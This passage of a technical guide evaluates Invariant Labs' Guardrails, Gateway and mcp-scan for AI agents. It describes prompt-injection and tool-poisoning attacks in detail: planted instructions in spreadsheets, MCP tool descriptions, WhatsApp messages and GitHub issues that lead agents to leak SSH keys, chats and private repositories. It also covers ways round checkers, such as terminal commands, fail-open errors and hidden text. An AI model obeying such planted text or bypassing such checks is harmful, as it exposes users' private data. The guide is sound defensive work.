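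5. The model obeys the attacker and responds with a call to `send_email`. The rule matches, so Gateway returns an HTTP error instead of the response. The program never receives the call and cannot run it.

The error includes the rule, its message and the position of the matching parts. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Security* gives a sample in which the error is a "BadRequest". If the program doesn't catch it, the assistant stops, which prevents the leak but leaves the user without an explanation.

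Invariant Labs says the input check runs before the model call, but it also advertises that Gateway saves time by checking while the model is working. If the check and the call overlap, the conversation has already reached the model provider by the time an input rule fires. Gateway can still withhold the response, but developers can't rely on such a rule to keep access keys from the provider.

Gateway also supports streaming, in which the response arrives piece by piece. Invariant Labs does not say whether Gateway holds back the stream until it has checked the whole response, so a developer who shows streamed text to users would need to test this.

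Rules sent in a header have to be sent with every request. The developer can instead store them in an Explorer project, and Gateway fetches them from there. According to Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Explorer*, changes to the stored rules take effect within seconds, without a new release of the agent. This is useful in an emergency, but a faulty `Block` rule reaches every agent in the project just as quickly.

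### Old violations and failures of the checker

A trace keeps growing, so an event that broke a rule can still be in it twenty steps later. If the checker reported that event every time it checked the trace, the agent could do nothing more.

The July 2024 version of the loop added the model's response to the trace and then checked the whole trace, so a program that caught the exception and carried on still had the forbidden call in its list. The November version checks the response first and adds it only if it passes. It also keeps past and pending events in separate lists, so the monitor can ignore matches made up entirely of past events. It can still match a pattern that combines the two, such as an earlier `get_inbox` call followed by a new outside email.

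When Gateway blocks a response, the agent never receives it, so the next request does not contain it. Blocked input is harder to handle because the message is already in the program's own list. For example, if a rule forbids any mention of *Fight Club* and the user mentions it, a program that just adds the next question to the list will send the forbidden message again. Invariant Labs does not document whether Gateway ignores violations it has already reported.

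The safest approach is for the program to remove or replace the message at the position given in the error. It should replace a tool output rather than delete it, because OpenAI's interface expects an output for every tool call. A short note that a rule withheld the content is enough.

Invariant Labs also does not document what Gateway does when the checker fails. If Gateway is unreachable, the agent stops, because its program has no other address for the model. If Gateway is running but the rule engine or a detector is down, Gateway could either refuse the request or let it through unchecked. A developer can test this by running a private Gateway, cutting its connection to the checking service and sending a message that a rule forbids.

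When the checker runs in the agent's own loop, the outcome depends on the developer's code. If an error handler catches every exception and carries on, the action goes through even when a detector crashes or a rule fires.

### Gateway in front of an MCP server

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The client, an application such as Cursor or Claude, starts the server as a separate program and exchanges messages with it. To insert Gateway, the user changes the start command in the client's configuration, as in this entry for an invented email server:

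```
"email-server": {
  "command": "uvx",
  "args": ["invariant-gateway@latest", "mcp",
           "--project-name", "email-assistant",
           "--push-explorer",
           "--exec", "npx", "my-email-server"],
  "env": {"INVARIANT_API_KEY": "..."}
}
```

The client now starts Gateway, which starts the real server and relays messages in both directions. This method does not accept rules from code, so they have to be in the Explorer project. The method also works with applications that do not let the user change the model provider's address.

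For a remote server, the client connects to a local Gateway and gives the server's real address in a header. The package page, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway*, has sample code for this, but it is missing a comma and won't run as printed. The sample for Streamable HTTP, one of MCP's connection types, also uses the address for SSE, another type, which is probably a copying error.

A user who wraps two MCP servers in Gateway runs two Gateway processes. If one server reads email and the other posts to a chat service, a rule that links the two actions works only if both appear in one trace. Invariant Labs does not specify whether Gateway combines the two processes' traces. A user can check by having the agent read a harmless email and then post a message, to see whether the rule fires.

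### Scanning tool descriptions with mcp-scan

In late 2025, mcp-scan had two main functions, `scan` and `proxy`. The `scan` function inspects tools before an agent uses them. Every MCP server provides descriptions of its tools, which the model reads as text. An attacker can hide instructions in these descriptions, which is called tool poisoning.

According to Invariant Labs' *mcp-scan*, the command finds the configuration files of clients such as Claude, Cursor and Windsurf, connects to the servers listed in them and retrieves the tool descriptions. It checks the descriptions on the user's machine and also sends them, with the tool names, to an Invariant Labs service. It uses hashes, short fingerprints of the tools, to detect later changes.

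The scanner has to start a local server to connect to it, so scanning a malicious one runs its code. Someone who doubts a server's origin should scan it in an isolated environment. A clean result covers only what the scan inspected, so the server can still return planted instructions when the agent calls one of its tools.

### The proxy and its rule file

`proxy` checked calls and outputs while the agent was running. It inserted a local Gateway into the clients' configuration files and removed it on exit, so the user didn't have to edit each entry by hand. Snyk has since removed this function and renamed the tool.

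Protection lasted only while the command was running. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* adds that it covered only supported clients, some of which needed a restart first. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent had used no tools or its traffic was bypassing the proxy.

The rules were in a YAML file, a text format that uses indentation to group settings. This example follows the layout in Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in mcp-scan*, with the corrected address pattern from the section on writing rules:

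```
cursor:
  servers:
    email-server:
      guardrails:
        secrets: block
        pii: log
        custom_guardrails:
          - name: "Company recipients only"
            id: "company_recipients"
            action: block
            content: |
              raise "recipient outside the company" if:
                (call: ToolCall)
                call is tool:send_email
                not match("^[a-z0-9._+-]+@ourcompany[.]com$",
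                          call.function.arguments.to.lower())
      tools:
        delete_message:
          enabled: false
```

These settings apply only when Cursor uses `email-server`. `block` and `log` work as they do in Explorer, except that `log` prints its notice in the terminal. The last two lines switch off a tool completely, which is more reliable than trying to describe every harmful use of it.

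The proxy had four built-in rules: `links`, `secrets`, `pii` and `moderated`. They only logged unless the file specified another action, and a rule did not run if a software package it needed was missing. A setting for one tool overrode the setting for its server. Custom rules did not support these overrides, so relaxing one for a single tool required editing the rule itself.

Darknet's *mcp-scan* (2025), a description on a website about hacking tools, also recommends logging before blocking. For example, in a sample log from Invariant Labs, an agent searches for scientific papers and the `pii` rule reports personal data in 124 places. The visible results are public listings with authors' names, so most of these reports are probably useless. If the rule had been set to `block`, the agent could not have used the search.

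Invariant Labs called the rule file `guardrails-config.yml` in the documentation and `guardrails_config.yml` on the project page, which also left out the `servers` level. If the proxy did not find a file under the name it expected, it would presumably have used only the built-in rules, which block nothing. A temporary rule that blocks every call would have shown whether the proxy was reading the file.

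### What leaves the user's machine

The methods differ in how much they send to outside services, apart from what the agent already sends to its model provider.

| Method | Where the rules run | Additional data sent out |
|---|---|---|
| `LocalPolicy` | User's machine | None, unless a detector calls an outside model |
| `Policy` in the 2025 package | Invariant Labs' service | The trace |
| Hosted Gateway | Invariant Labs' service | The conversation and the model provider's key |
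| Self-hosted Gateway, default settings | Unclear | Traces, sent to Explorer |
| `mcp-scan scan` | Both | Tool names and descriptions |
| `mcp-scan proxy` | User's machine | None, unless a detector calls an outside model |

The 2024 examples use the class `Policy` without a key. In the 2025 package, a class with the same name requires a key and sends the trace to Invariant Labs' own service. A developer who adds the key while updating old code may start uploading private mail without noticing.

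Invariant Labs' *Self-Hosted Gateway* recommends a private instance to organisations that want more control, for example to comply with their security policies. But by default that instance sends its traces to the public Explorer. To keep them in-house, the organisation has to run its own Explorer and change `INVARIANT_API_URL`. For MCP traffic, Gateway uses the Invariant key to check rules as well as to upload traces, which suggests that the checks may also depend on a remote service.

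`scan` attaches a permanent anonymous identifier to each user's scans. The `--opt-out` option removes the identifier, but the scan must still send the tool descriptions. The `inspect` command prints the descriptions without verifying them. Invariant Labs promised that everything in the proxy ran locally without outside services, but the built-in rule `moderated` required an OpenAI key.

### What each placement misses

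An MCP proxy checks only MCP traffic, so it misses calls to the built-in tools that coding assistants such as Cursor use to edit files and run commands. If a rule blocks `send_email`, the agent can still send the same data with a terminal command. An agent that can run commands under the user's account may also be able to edit the rule file or the client's configuration.

Wherever the checker is installed, it cannot detect what happens inside a tool server. For example, an email server's code might add a hidden copy to every message. When the agent calls `send_email` with Peter as the only recipient, the server reports success and the trace contains no sign of the hidden copy. The defence is to inspect the server's code or restrict its network access.

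MCP traffic also omits the user's messages and the model's text. If the user pastes a customer list into the chat and the agent emails it to a stranger, the MCP server receives only the email. A rule that looks for customer data in an earlier tool output will find no match, and a rule that compares the email with the user's request cannot work there.

When Gateway sits in front of the model, it sees the user's messages, but only those in the request. With some newer interfaces, the provider stores the conversation and the program sends only what is new. Gateway would then miss the earlier steps unless it had stored them itself. Providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and Gateway sees those tool calls only after they have finished.

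Running the checker in the agent's own loop gives it the most information, because the agent program has the conversation and runs the tools itself. However, the developer has to remember to add the check everywhere the program can call a tool.

### OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source platform for software development agents, built the Invariant checker into its product. Its *Security* readme describes an optional "security analyzer" that looked for leaked secrets, security problems in Python code and malicious shell commands. In mid-2025 this was the only analyzer registered in OpenHands.

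OpenHands' code started Invariant's server in a Docker container, an isolated environment on the user's machine. Before each action, the analyzer passed the earlier events and the new action to the monitor as separate inputs. The analyzer added the action to the history even if it had triggered a rule, because the user might still approve it.

In OpenHands, a rule helped rate an action's risk rather than blocking the action directly. The analyzer searched the rule's error for a label such as `risk=high` and gave the action that rating. With confirmation mode on, it approved actions below a threshold, medium by default, and left the others to the user. After a false alarm, the user only had to click to continue.

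An error without a label counted as low risk, so if a developer copied a rule from Invariant Labs' documentation without adding a label, the rule would fire but OpenHands would still approve the action. The analyzer also added tool outputs to the history without checking them, so a rule about an output alone might never fire.

If the check itself failed, the analyzer logged a warning, rated the action "unknown" and compared that rating with the same threshold. Unknown probably ranked below medium, in which case a broken checker led to automatic approval.

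For browsing agents, OpenHands added two checks that did not use the rule language. A language model judged whether the user's task was appropriate and whether text the agent typed into a web form was harmful. Both checks were off by default.

The current product lacks the integration. A later fork of OpenHands still describes it, alongside an analyzer from the company Gray Swan. But as of April 2026, OpenHands' page on the newer development kit, also titled *Security*, lists only two analyzers, neither based on Invariant. One performs no analysis, and the other uses a risk rating that the agent's model adds to each of its tool calls.

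The newer design handles missing ratings more safely, because by default the user must confirm any action whose risk is unknown. It also needs no container and no extra model call. However, an attacker whose planted text has taken control of the model can also make it rate the harmful action as low risk.

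## Testing rules against documented attacks

Invariant Labs has described several attacks on real agents in enough detail to check a rule against them by hand. The three below differ in where the attacker puts the instructions: a spreadsheet, a tool description, and a GitHub bug report.

### A link preview that leaks a spreadsheet

In the Slack attack from 2024, a planted comment gets an agent to add a link containing the spreadsheet's contents to its summary, and Slack leaks them by opening the link for a preview. Balunović and colleagues wrote a rule against this, shown here in the later syntax with new names for the variables:

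```
is_document(out: ToolOutput) :=
    out is tool:gsheets_read or out is tool:gdocs_read

raise "no link previews after reading a document" if:
    (doc: ToolOutput) -> (post: ToolCall)
    is_document(doc)
    post is tool:send_slack_message({ link_preview: true })
```

The rule connects a tool that returns private data (the source) to a tool that may pass data to outsiders (the sink). It fires when the agent calls `send_slack_message`, before the program sends anything. By then the agent has read the planted comment and put the link in its summary, but neither step does harm until the message reaches Slack.

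The paper does not report a run in which the analyzer blocked the attack on either of the two systems that had leaked data. Its case for the rule rests on the rule's definition, and the rule works only if its tool names match the agent's. In the paper's diagram of the attack, the agent calls `read_sheet` and then `send_slack_msg` with an argument named `preview`, but the printed rule matches none of these names. The diagram is probably shorthand, but a developer who copies the rule has to adapt all three names.

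A less obvious gap is that Slack shows previews by default. If the agent leaves out the `link_preview` argument, the tool may still send the message with a preview, and the rule has no value to compare with `true`. It is safer to insist that the agent switch previews off:

```
    post is tool:send_slack_message
    not (post is tool:send_slack_message({ link_preview: false }))
```

Replacing the last line with these two should make the rule also fire when the argument is missing. A short test trace without the argument will show whether it does in the installed version.

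The rule restricts legitimate use only slightly. After reading any spreadsheet or document, the agent can't send a message with previews for the rest of the trace, even if the message has nothing to do with the document. The owner still gets the summary and loses only the thumbnails. Invariant Labs suggested in July 2024 that a program could return the rule's error to the agent as feedback, or ask a person to confirm the action. Feedback works well here because the agent can resend the message with previews off.

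If the Slack tool has no preview setting, the rule would have to forbid every Slack message after the agent has read a document, which would block the task that the owner asked for. A better fix is to change the tool's code so that it always switches previews off, which makes the rule unnecessary.

Turning off previews doesn't remove the link either. If the owner clicks it, the browser sends the spreadsheet's contents to the attacker, just as Slack would have done. A stricter rule could forbid any link to an unapproved site, but customers mention other websites for innocent reasons, and a summary that quoted such an address would trigger the rule.

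The same leak appeared again in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes it in a Slack server for MCP that Anthropic had published and no longer maintains. In the demonstration, the user asks Claude Desktop to analyse a document, and the agent leaks a message from a private Slack channel. The 2024 rule would need changes to catch this because its sources of private data don't include Slack. It fires only if the agent has first read a Google document or spreadsheet.

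### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, described tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model in an MCP tool's description. The user usually sees only the tool's name or a shortened description. The company's example was a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read two private files and pass their contents in an extra argument without mentioning it. One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, often including passwords, and the other held an SSH key, which gives access to remote computers.

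Invariant Labs tried this on the coding assistant Cursor, which read the files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

In a second experiment, the user connected a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The description of the adding tool now contained instructions about the other server's `send_email` tool, and Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works even if the agent never uses the malicious tool, because the tool's description is in the model's context as soon as the server is connected.

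*MCP Security Notification* also warns of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, combined both techniques. The malicious server first offered a fact-of-the-day tool with a harmless description. On its second start, it switched to a description that told the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and append the user's chat history. The agent followed these instructions using only the trusted WhatsApp server. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen text beyond the edge of the approval window, so only a short greeting was visible.

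Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack with no malicious server. The attacker sends the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent reads when it lists the chats. The text from the first version did not work unchanged, and the researchers had to imitate the format of the tool's output before the agent obeyed and leaked the user's contacts. They suggest this version may have been harder because models give less weight to tool outputs than to tool descriptions.

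These were the vendor's own demonstrations, but researchers in Singapore and Beijing later tested the basic attack independently. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a poisoned tool description 15 times in each of ten combinations of application and model. It succeeded in 89.3% of trials. The attack never worked on GPT-4o in Cursor, but it worked every time on the same model in another application. When the researchers gave that application Cursor's system prompt, the success rate dropped from 100% to 6.7%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the size of that drop suggests that the application matters as much as the model.

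### What a rule can still catch

Rules can't match a tool's description, because it isn't an event in the trace, so they can miss it. In the first WhatsApp attack, a proxy in front of the malicious server would record no calls. Isolating that server wouldn't help either, as Invariant Labs points out, because the attack works through the text that the model reads.

A rule can still match what the agent does as a result. For the adding tool, the best moment is when the agent tries to open the key:

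```
raise "the agent may not read SSH keys" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    call is tool:read_file
    ".ssh/" in call.function.arguments.path
```

This rarely interferes with legitimate work, because a coding assistant rarely needs to read a private key. But Cursor normally reads files with a built-in tool, which an MCP proxy doesn't cover, so the checker has to run in the agent's own loop or in front of the model. The first call a proxy could check is the one to the adding tool, whose arguments already contain the key. The `secrets` detector would not help there, because it does not recognise SSH keys.

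For the redirected emails, a rule that limits recipients to the user's company would fire at the call to `send_email`. It does not need to know why the agent chose the wrong address. WhatsApp has no company domain, so the user would need a list of approved numbers:

```
raise "message to an unapproved number" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    call is tool:send_message
    not (call.function.arguments.recipient in
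         ["+12025550100", "+12025550101"])
```

Invariant Labs did not print a rule for either WhatsApp attack. The table compares this one with three others that a developer might try.

| Rule | Malicious server | Planted message | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved numbers | Stops it | Stops it | The user has to add each new contact |
| Only numbers that appear in the chat list | Stops it | May miss it | No messages to new contacts |
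| No `send_message` after `list_chats` | Stops the leak of the history, but not the redirection | Stops it | The agent can't reply to chats it has listed |
| No long runs of spaces in a message | Stops this version | Stops this version | Almost none |

Limiting the agent to numbers in the chat list doesn't stop an attacker who sends a planted message, because sending it puts their number in the list. They can then name that number as the destination.

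The rule about spaces would catch both published versions of the attack with hardly any false alarms, which shows how easy it is to stop an attack once it is public. An attacker could get past the rule by leaving out the spaces, since their only purpose is to hide the stolen text from a user who checks each call.

### Scanning descriptions and detecting changes

Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, a scanner for this gap, on 11 April 2025. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), it searches each tool description for hidden instructions, looks for descriptions that refer to tools on another server, and stores a hash of each description to detect later changes. The adding tool should fail the first check, and both shadowing attacks should fail the second.

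The hash is meant to detect when a server later changes its descriptions. If the user scans the fact-of-the-day server while its description is still harmless, the scan finds nothing wrong and records the hash. A scan after the switch produces a different hash and reports the change. However, the `scan` command runs only when the user calls it. If the server switches on Tuesday and the user scans every Monday, the agent works with the malicious description for six days. Invariant Labs notes that such a server could also limit the attack to a short period or to certain users, in which case a scan at any other time would find the harmless text.

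Change detection also produces false alarms, because developers change descriptions when they fix a mistake or add a feature. A different hash shows only that the text has changed, so the user has to read the new version and judge it. A matching hash doesn't prove that a description is safe, because it may have been malicious from the start.

In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the open-source developer Simon Willison (2025) wanted the applications themselves to do this work. He thought they could at least prevent rug pulls by showing users the original tool description and alerting them whenever it changes. Those alerts would catch changes made between weekly scans. He did not consider the remaining problems a defect of MCP, since the same danger exists whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text, and he had no general remedy for it. On the day Invariant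 Labs added its second WhatsApp attack, which used a planted message and no malicious server, he raised the same possibility.

Zhao and colleagues also tested mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. It flagged four, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. This 3% rate is a harsh measure, because most of the servers used attacks that the scanner doesn't look for, such as malicious code that runs at startup. But even among the ten servers built to have poisoned descriptions, mcp-scan found at most four. A second scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the server's code. It found far more of the malicious code but was also weak on misleading text, and it took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server.

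### A public issue that exposes a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues, read and change files, and open pull requests (proposals to change a project).

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, describes an attack the company staged on an AI agent. The company set up a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones on the same account. In the public repository, it placed a malicious issue asking for more information about the project's author. A user then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request that anyone could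 read. This exposed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

All the tools worked as designed. By default, Claude Desktop asks for approval before each call, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow".

Its proposed rule confines a session to one repository. This version has new variable names and fills in a list of actions that the post abbreviates:

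```
raise "only one repository per session" if:
    (first: ToolCall) -> (later: ToolCall)
    first.function.name in ["list_issues", "get_file_contents",
        "create_or_update_file", "create_pull_request"]
    later.function.name in ["list_issues", "get_file_contents",
        "create_or_update_file", "create_pull_request"]
    (first.function.arguments.repo != later.function.arguments.repo or
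     first.function.arguments.owner != later.function.arguments.owner)
```

A simplified trace of the attack has seven events. The owner is the same throughout.

| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Message` | User: look at the open issues in `pacman` |
| 2 | `ToolCall` | `list_issues` in `pacman` |
| 3 | `ToolOutput` | The issues, including the malicious one |
| 4 | `ToolCall` | `get_file_contents` in `jupiter-star`, which is private |
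| 5 | `ToolOutput` | The private file |
| 6 | `ToolCall` | `create_or_update_file` in `pacman` |
| 7 | `ToolCall` | `create_pull_request` in `pacman` |

The four tool calls form six ordered pairs. In a recorded trace, the rule matches three of them: events 2 and 4, 4 and 6, and 4 and 7. In the other three pairs, both calls name the same repository, `pacman`. When the checker runs live, it stops the agent at event 4, because events 2 and 4 already name different repositories. The private file therefore never enters the conversation and can't be leaked at events 6 and 7.

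This is an early and reliable place to stop the attack, but the rule has to list the right actions. GitHub's server also has search tools, such as `search_repositories`, that take a query instead of a repository name. If the list omits that tool, the agent could use it to find the names of the user's private projects and then write them into `pacman`. The rule would not stop this, because every call it compares would concern `pacman`. Adding the tool to the list might not help, because Invariant Labs does not document how the checker treats a missing `repo` argument. A separate rule that forbids searches after reading issues would be clearer.

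### One repository, or no public writing after private reading

The one-repository rule blocks a lot of ordinary work. A developer may want to read a private library while fixing an application that uses it, or make the same correction in two public projects. Neither task exposes anything, but both involve two repositories. A narrower rule targets the leak itself:

```
raise "no public writing after private reading" if:
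    (read: ToolCall) -> (write: ToolCall)
    read.function.arguments.repo in ["jupiter-star"]
    write.function.name in ["create_or_update_file", "create_pull_request"]
    write.function.arguments.repo in ["pacman"]
```

On the same trace, this rule fires at event 6. The list needs to include `create_or_update_file`, because a file written to a public repository is public before the agent opens the pull request. The rule also needs up-to-date lists of private and public repositories. It lets the private file into the conversation, so an agent with another way to send data, such as a web search, could still leak it.

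A commenter called losvedir raised a simpler option in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a Hacker News discussion. GitHub issues access tokens that work for only one repository. If the agent has such a token for `pacman`, GitHub itself refuses the request at event 4.

| Task | One-repository rule | Narrower rule | Token for one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Blocked at event 4 | Blocked at event 6 | Fails at event 4 |
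| Fix a bug in one repository | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Make the same change in two public repositories | Blocked | Allowed | Fails |
| Read a private library while fixing a private application | Blocked | Allowed | Fails |
| Write public release notes from private notes | Blocked | Blocked | Fails |

The one-repository rule and the token give the same result in every row. Invariant Labs argues that tokens are too rigid, and its rule does let the agent work in a different repository each session without a new token. But the token also covers search tools and commands that the agent runs in a terminal, so it is the better protection for someone who works in one project for weeks. Unlike a token, the narrower rule lets the agent read private repositories or write to public ones, and forbids only the combination.

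### A flaw in the server or in the agent

Invariant Labs opens its post by announcing a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's server, but later explains that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by changing the server. It attributes the problem to how people put agents together.

Most commentators agreed. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called the case a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He had worried about users combining MCP servers that each had some of these abilities, but found that GitHub's server alone had all three. He did not know the best fix and advised users to be very careful. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also found no bug in the server, and blamed careless use and the weak security design of MCP itself. The protocol's design explains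 this attack less well, since it needed only an agent with the user's access rights and a public text to read.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the server. Once an access token is configured, the server can read every file the token covers without asking for confirmation each time. More frequent requests would help only if users read them, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* expected users to tire of them. It judged that Guardrails and mcp-scan were not a complete fix either. Dhanave (2025), in *GitHub MCP exploited*, was more favourable to the approach and recommended combining data-flow rules with checks of tool outputs for injections.

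In August, GitHub (2025) changed its server to inspect tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials. This stops an agent from publishing an access key, but not the user's salary or travel plans, which are not credentials. In December, GitHub (2025) added two more defences. One, which is on by default, removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. It would not have affected the demonstration, because the malicious issue was in plain view.

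The other, Lockdown mode, is optional and addresses the attack's root cause. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any text written by people who don't have permission to change the project. This would block an outsider's malicious issue but also an outsider's honest bug report, which is why DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude. GitHub's announcement lists the affected tools, which read single issues and pull requests with their comments. The list doesn't include the tool that returns all open issues at once, which the agent in the demonstration used to find the malicious issue. A maintainer who relies on this mode has reason to test that tool too.

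GitHub's separate product for automated agent workflows has settings similar to the one-repository rule. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one setting that limits the agent to named repositories and another that sets how trustworthy text must be before the agent can see it. Both settings apply to GitHub's command-line program as well as the MCP server, whereas an MCP proxy does not cover the command-line program.

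The pattern nevertheless returned in that product more than a year after the first disclosure. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that on 6 July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a way to make these workflows leak private repositories through an ordinary-looking public issue. The attacker needed no code and no account on the victim's systems. The pattern's return in a new GitHub product supports the view that the weakness comes from what an agent can read and do rather than from a bug in one server.

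### The missing detection rate

Invariant Labs chose and staged the attacks before writing the rules, so its success against them doesn't show how well the rules would work against new attacks. It published a rule for two of the three cases. Even if someone had picked those two attacks at random and fixed the rules beforehand, catching both would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

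Invariant Labs has published one benchmark with numbers, *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* (2025), but it tested two checks that don't use the rule language. The benchmark used 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, such as writing a blackmail email. The OpenHands agent carried out 67 of them without protection, 38 with the model-based check on the text it typed into web pages, and none when the check on the user's request was added. The harmful requests came from the user, whereas in the three attacks above the user is the victim. The test also had no harmless tasks, so a check that refused everything would have scored just as well.

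No independent benchmark of the rules themselves seems to exist. Zhao and colleagues tested only the scanner. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a comparison of tools that look for weaknesses in MCP servers, left out the scanner's current version because that version examines a user's installed configuration, while the other tools examine server code.

GitLost would make a good test because the one-repository rule was written before the attack. Someone could run the unchanged rule on a trace of the attack, and on a few weeks of ordinary workflows to count how often it interrupts them.

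## Deciding whether to adopt it after the Snyk purchase

A team whose rules pass their tests still needs to know who will fix the checker when it breaks. Invariant Labs developed the checker as an independent company for little more than a year, and work on the language nearly stopped soon after Snyk bought the company.

### What Snyk bought

Snyk, which sells tools that find security flaws in software, announced the purchase on 24 June 2025. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE. In its press release, Snyk (2025) presented Invariant Labs mainly as a research firm and credited it with naming "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pulls". Guardrails appears only in the second half of the release, where Snyk describes it as a "transparent security layer" that developers can add to existing AI systems.

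Snyk Labs, the company's research arm, gave Guardrails more prominence in a post the same day. It listed Guardrails first, ahead of Explorer, Gateway and mcp-scan, and described Snyk's own code analysis as a natural fit for it. Neither announcement describes the rule language or commits Snyk to maintaining the open-source projects.

Marc Fischer, speaking for the founders, called agents "a powerful new class of software" that needs more oversight and stronger guarantees than traditional approaches provide. He welcomed Snyk as a company with the same outlook. His statement contains no plans for the products.

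Snyk Labs also compared the purchase with DeepCode, an earlier ETH Zurich spin-off whose team became central to Snyk's code analysis product. The comparison suggests Snyk wanted Invariant's team and ideas for its own platform more than it wanted another standalone tool.

### The state of each part

The GitHub page of Invariant Labs, as it stood in November 2025, gives the date of the last update to each repository.

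| Part | Last update | Days after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 5 June 2025 | 19 days before it |
| Gateway | 17 July 2025 | 23 |
| Documentation | 24 July 2025 | 30 |
| Rule language and checker | 28 July 2025 | 34 |
| Explorer | 20 October 2025 | 118 |
| mcp-scan | 3 November 2025 | 132 |

The language's repository saw a little more activity in 2026, but two indexes give different dates for it. MeshKore's *invariant* gives the last active date as 12 January 2026. SourcePulse's *invariant*, in a copy from June 2026, puts the last commit three months earlier, around March. The two may count different things. SourcePulse also lists the project's responsiveness as "Inactive" and shows no pull requests in the preceding 30 days.

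Whatever changed in early 2026 had not led to a new release by May, when version 0.3.5 was still the latest on the Invariant Labs package page. The repository's GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, rose from 359 in November 2025 to 413 in June 2026, but that is not evidence that anyone maintains the code.

It is less clear whether the hosted services are still running. In August 2026 Invariant Labs' launch post was still online and still described Guardrails as open source. The package page still directs users of the `Policy` class to the company's hosted service. But old pages can stay up after a service has stopped. Snyk's *What's new?* (2026) lists dozens of product changes from June to September 2026, but it includes no updates to Guardrails, Gateway or Explorer and no notice that they are closing.

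A team that still relies on the hosted service can test it by sending a trace that breaks a known rule and checking whether it returns the expected error. A correct result doesn't guarantee that the service will still be available next month. The team can avoid that risk by using `LocalPolicy`, which doesn't depend on the hosted service.

### From mcp-scan to Agent Scan

In November 2025, the Invariant Labs project page for mcp-scan still listed `proxy`, with its custom rules, alongside `scan`. The team had already stopped accepting outside contributions, saying it wanted to stabilise its releases. On 20 January 2026 the repository was still under Invariant's name, according to Ecosyste.ms. By May it belonged to Snyk and had become Snyk Agent Scan.

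Agent Scan is mcp-scan under a new name and owner. The Ecosyste.ms index lists the same creation time for both, down to the second, and the *snyk-agent-scan* entry in the Homebrew package manager gives mcp-scan as the former name. There is no separate project to switch to, although Gearscope's hands-on review, *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), recommends the older scanner as a community-maintained alternative.

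Snyk's May 2026 project page describes two modes. One scans the machine on request, and the other scans it at regular intervals and reports to Evo, Snyk's AI security platform. The page lists the commands `scan`, `inspect` and `help`, but not `proxy`.

That omission alone would be weak evidence, because the list is incomplete. When Gearscope ran version 0.5.4 on 22 May 2026, the help text showed `evo` and `guard`, which are missing from the list. It did not show `proxy`, so that command had almost certainly been removed by then. The package description for version 0.4.16, an earlier Snyk release, already refers to two modes and starts with scanning, so the change may date from the 0.4 series. The repository's `CHANGELOG.md` is the place to check for the exact version.

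Anyone who still needs the proxy has to install an old version of mcp-scan. In October 2026 the latest mcp-scan package from Invariant Labs was 2.1 kilobytes, far too small to contain a proxy, so old instructions that install `mcp-scan@latest` no longer provide one. The repository had 54 tagged versions in January 2026, and a developer can search them for the last one that includes the proxy.

The scanner has improved and now also inspects skills, the packaged instructions that many agents load. Before it starts a local MCP server, it shows the user the command and requires their consent, which reduces the danger of running a malicious server just by scanning it. But a scan now needs a Snyk account, and the scanner sends Snyk the skills as well as the tool descriptions. According to Gearscope, an installation that reports to a central server also sends the user name, the computer's name and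 up to 1,000 entries from the home directory, unless the user adds `--no-bootstrap`.

Snyk is investing in this tool. Ecosyste.ms counted 426 commits by 17 people in the year to August 2026, when version 0.6.0 came out. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner rank second and fourth by total commits, but those totals include their work before the purchase.

It is harder to tell whether the scanner still uses the Invariant language. In 2025 the scanner called Invariant's Guardrails service for part of its analysis. It now calls the Agent Scan API, and its published dependencies don't include the `invariant-ai` package. Snyk could still be evaluating Invariant rules on its servers, but users couldn't add their own.

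### Toxic flow analysis

On 29 July 2025, five weeks after the purchase, the Invariant team released a different way to look for dangerous sequences of tool calls. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a program that builds a graph of every order in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The program then searches the graph for sequences that would cause a security violation and scores each one.

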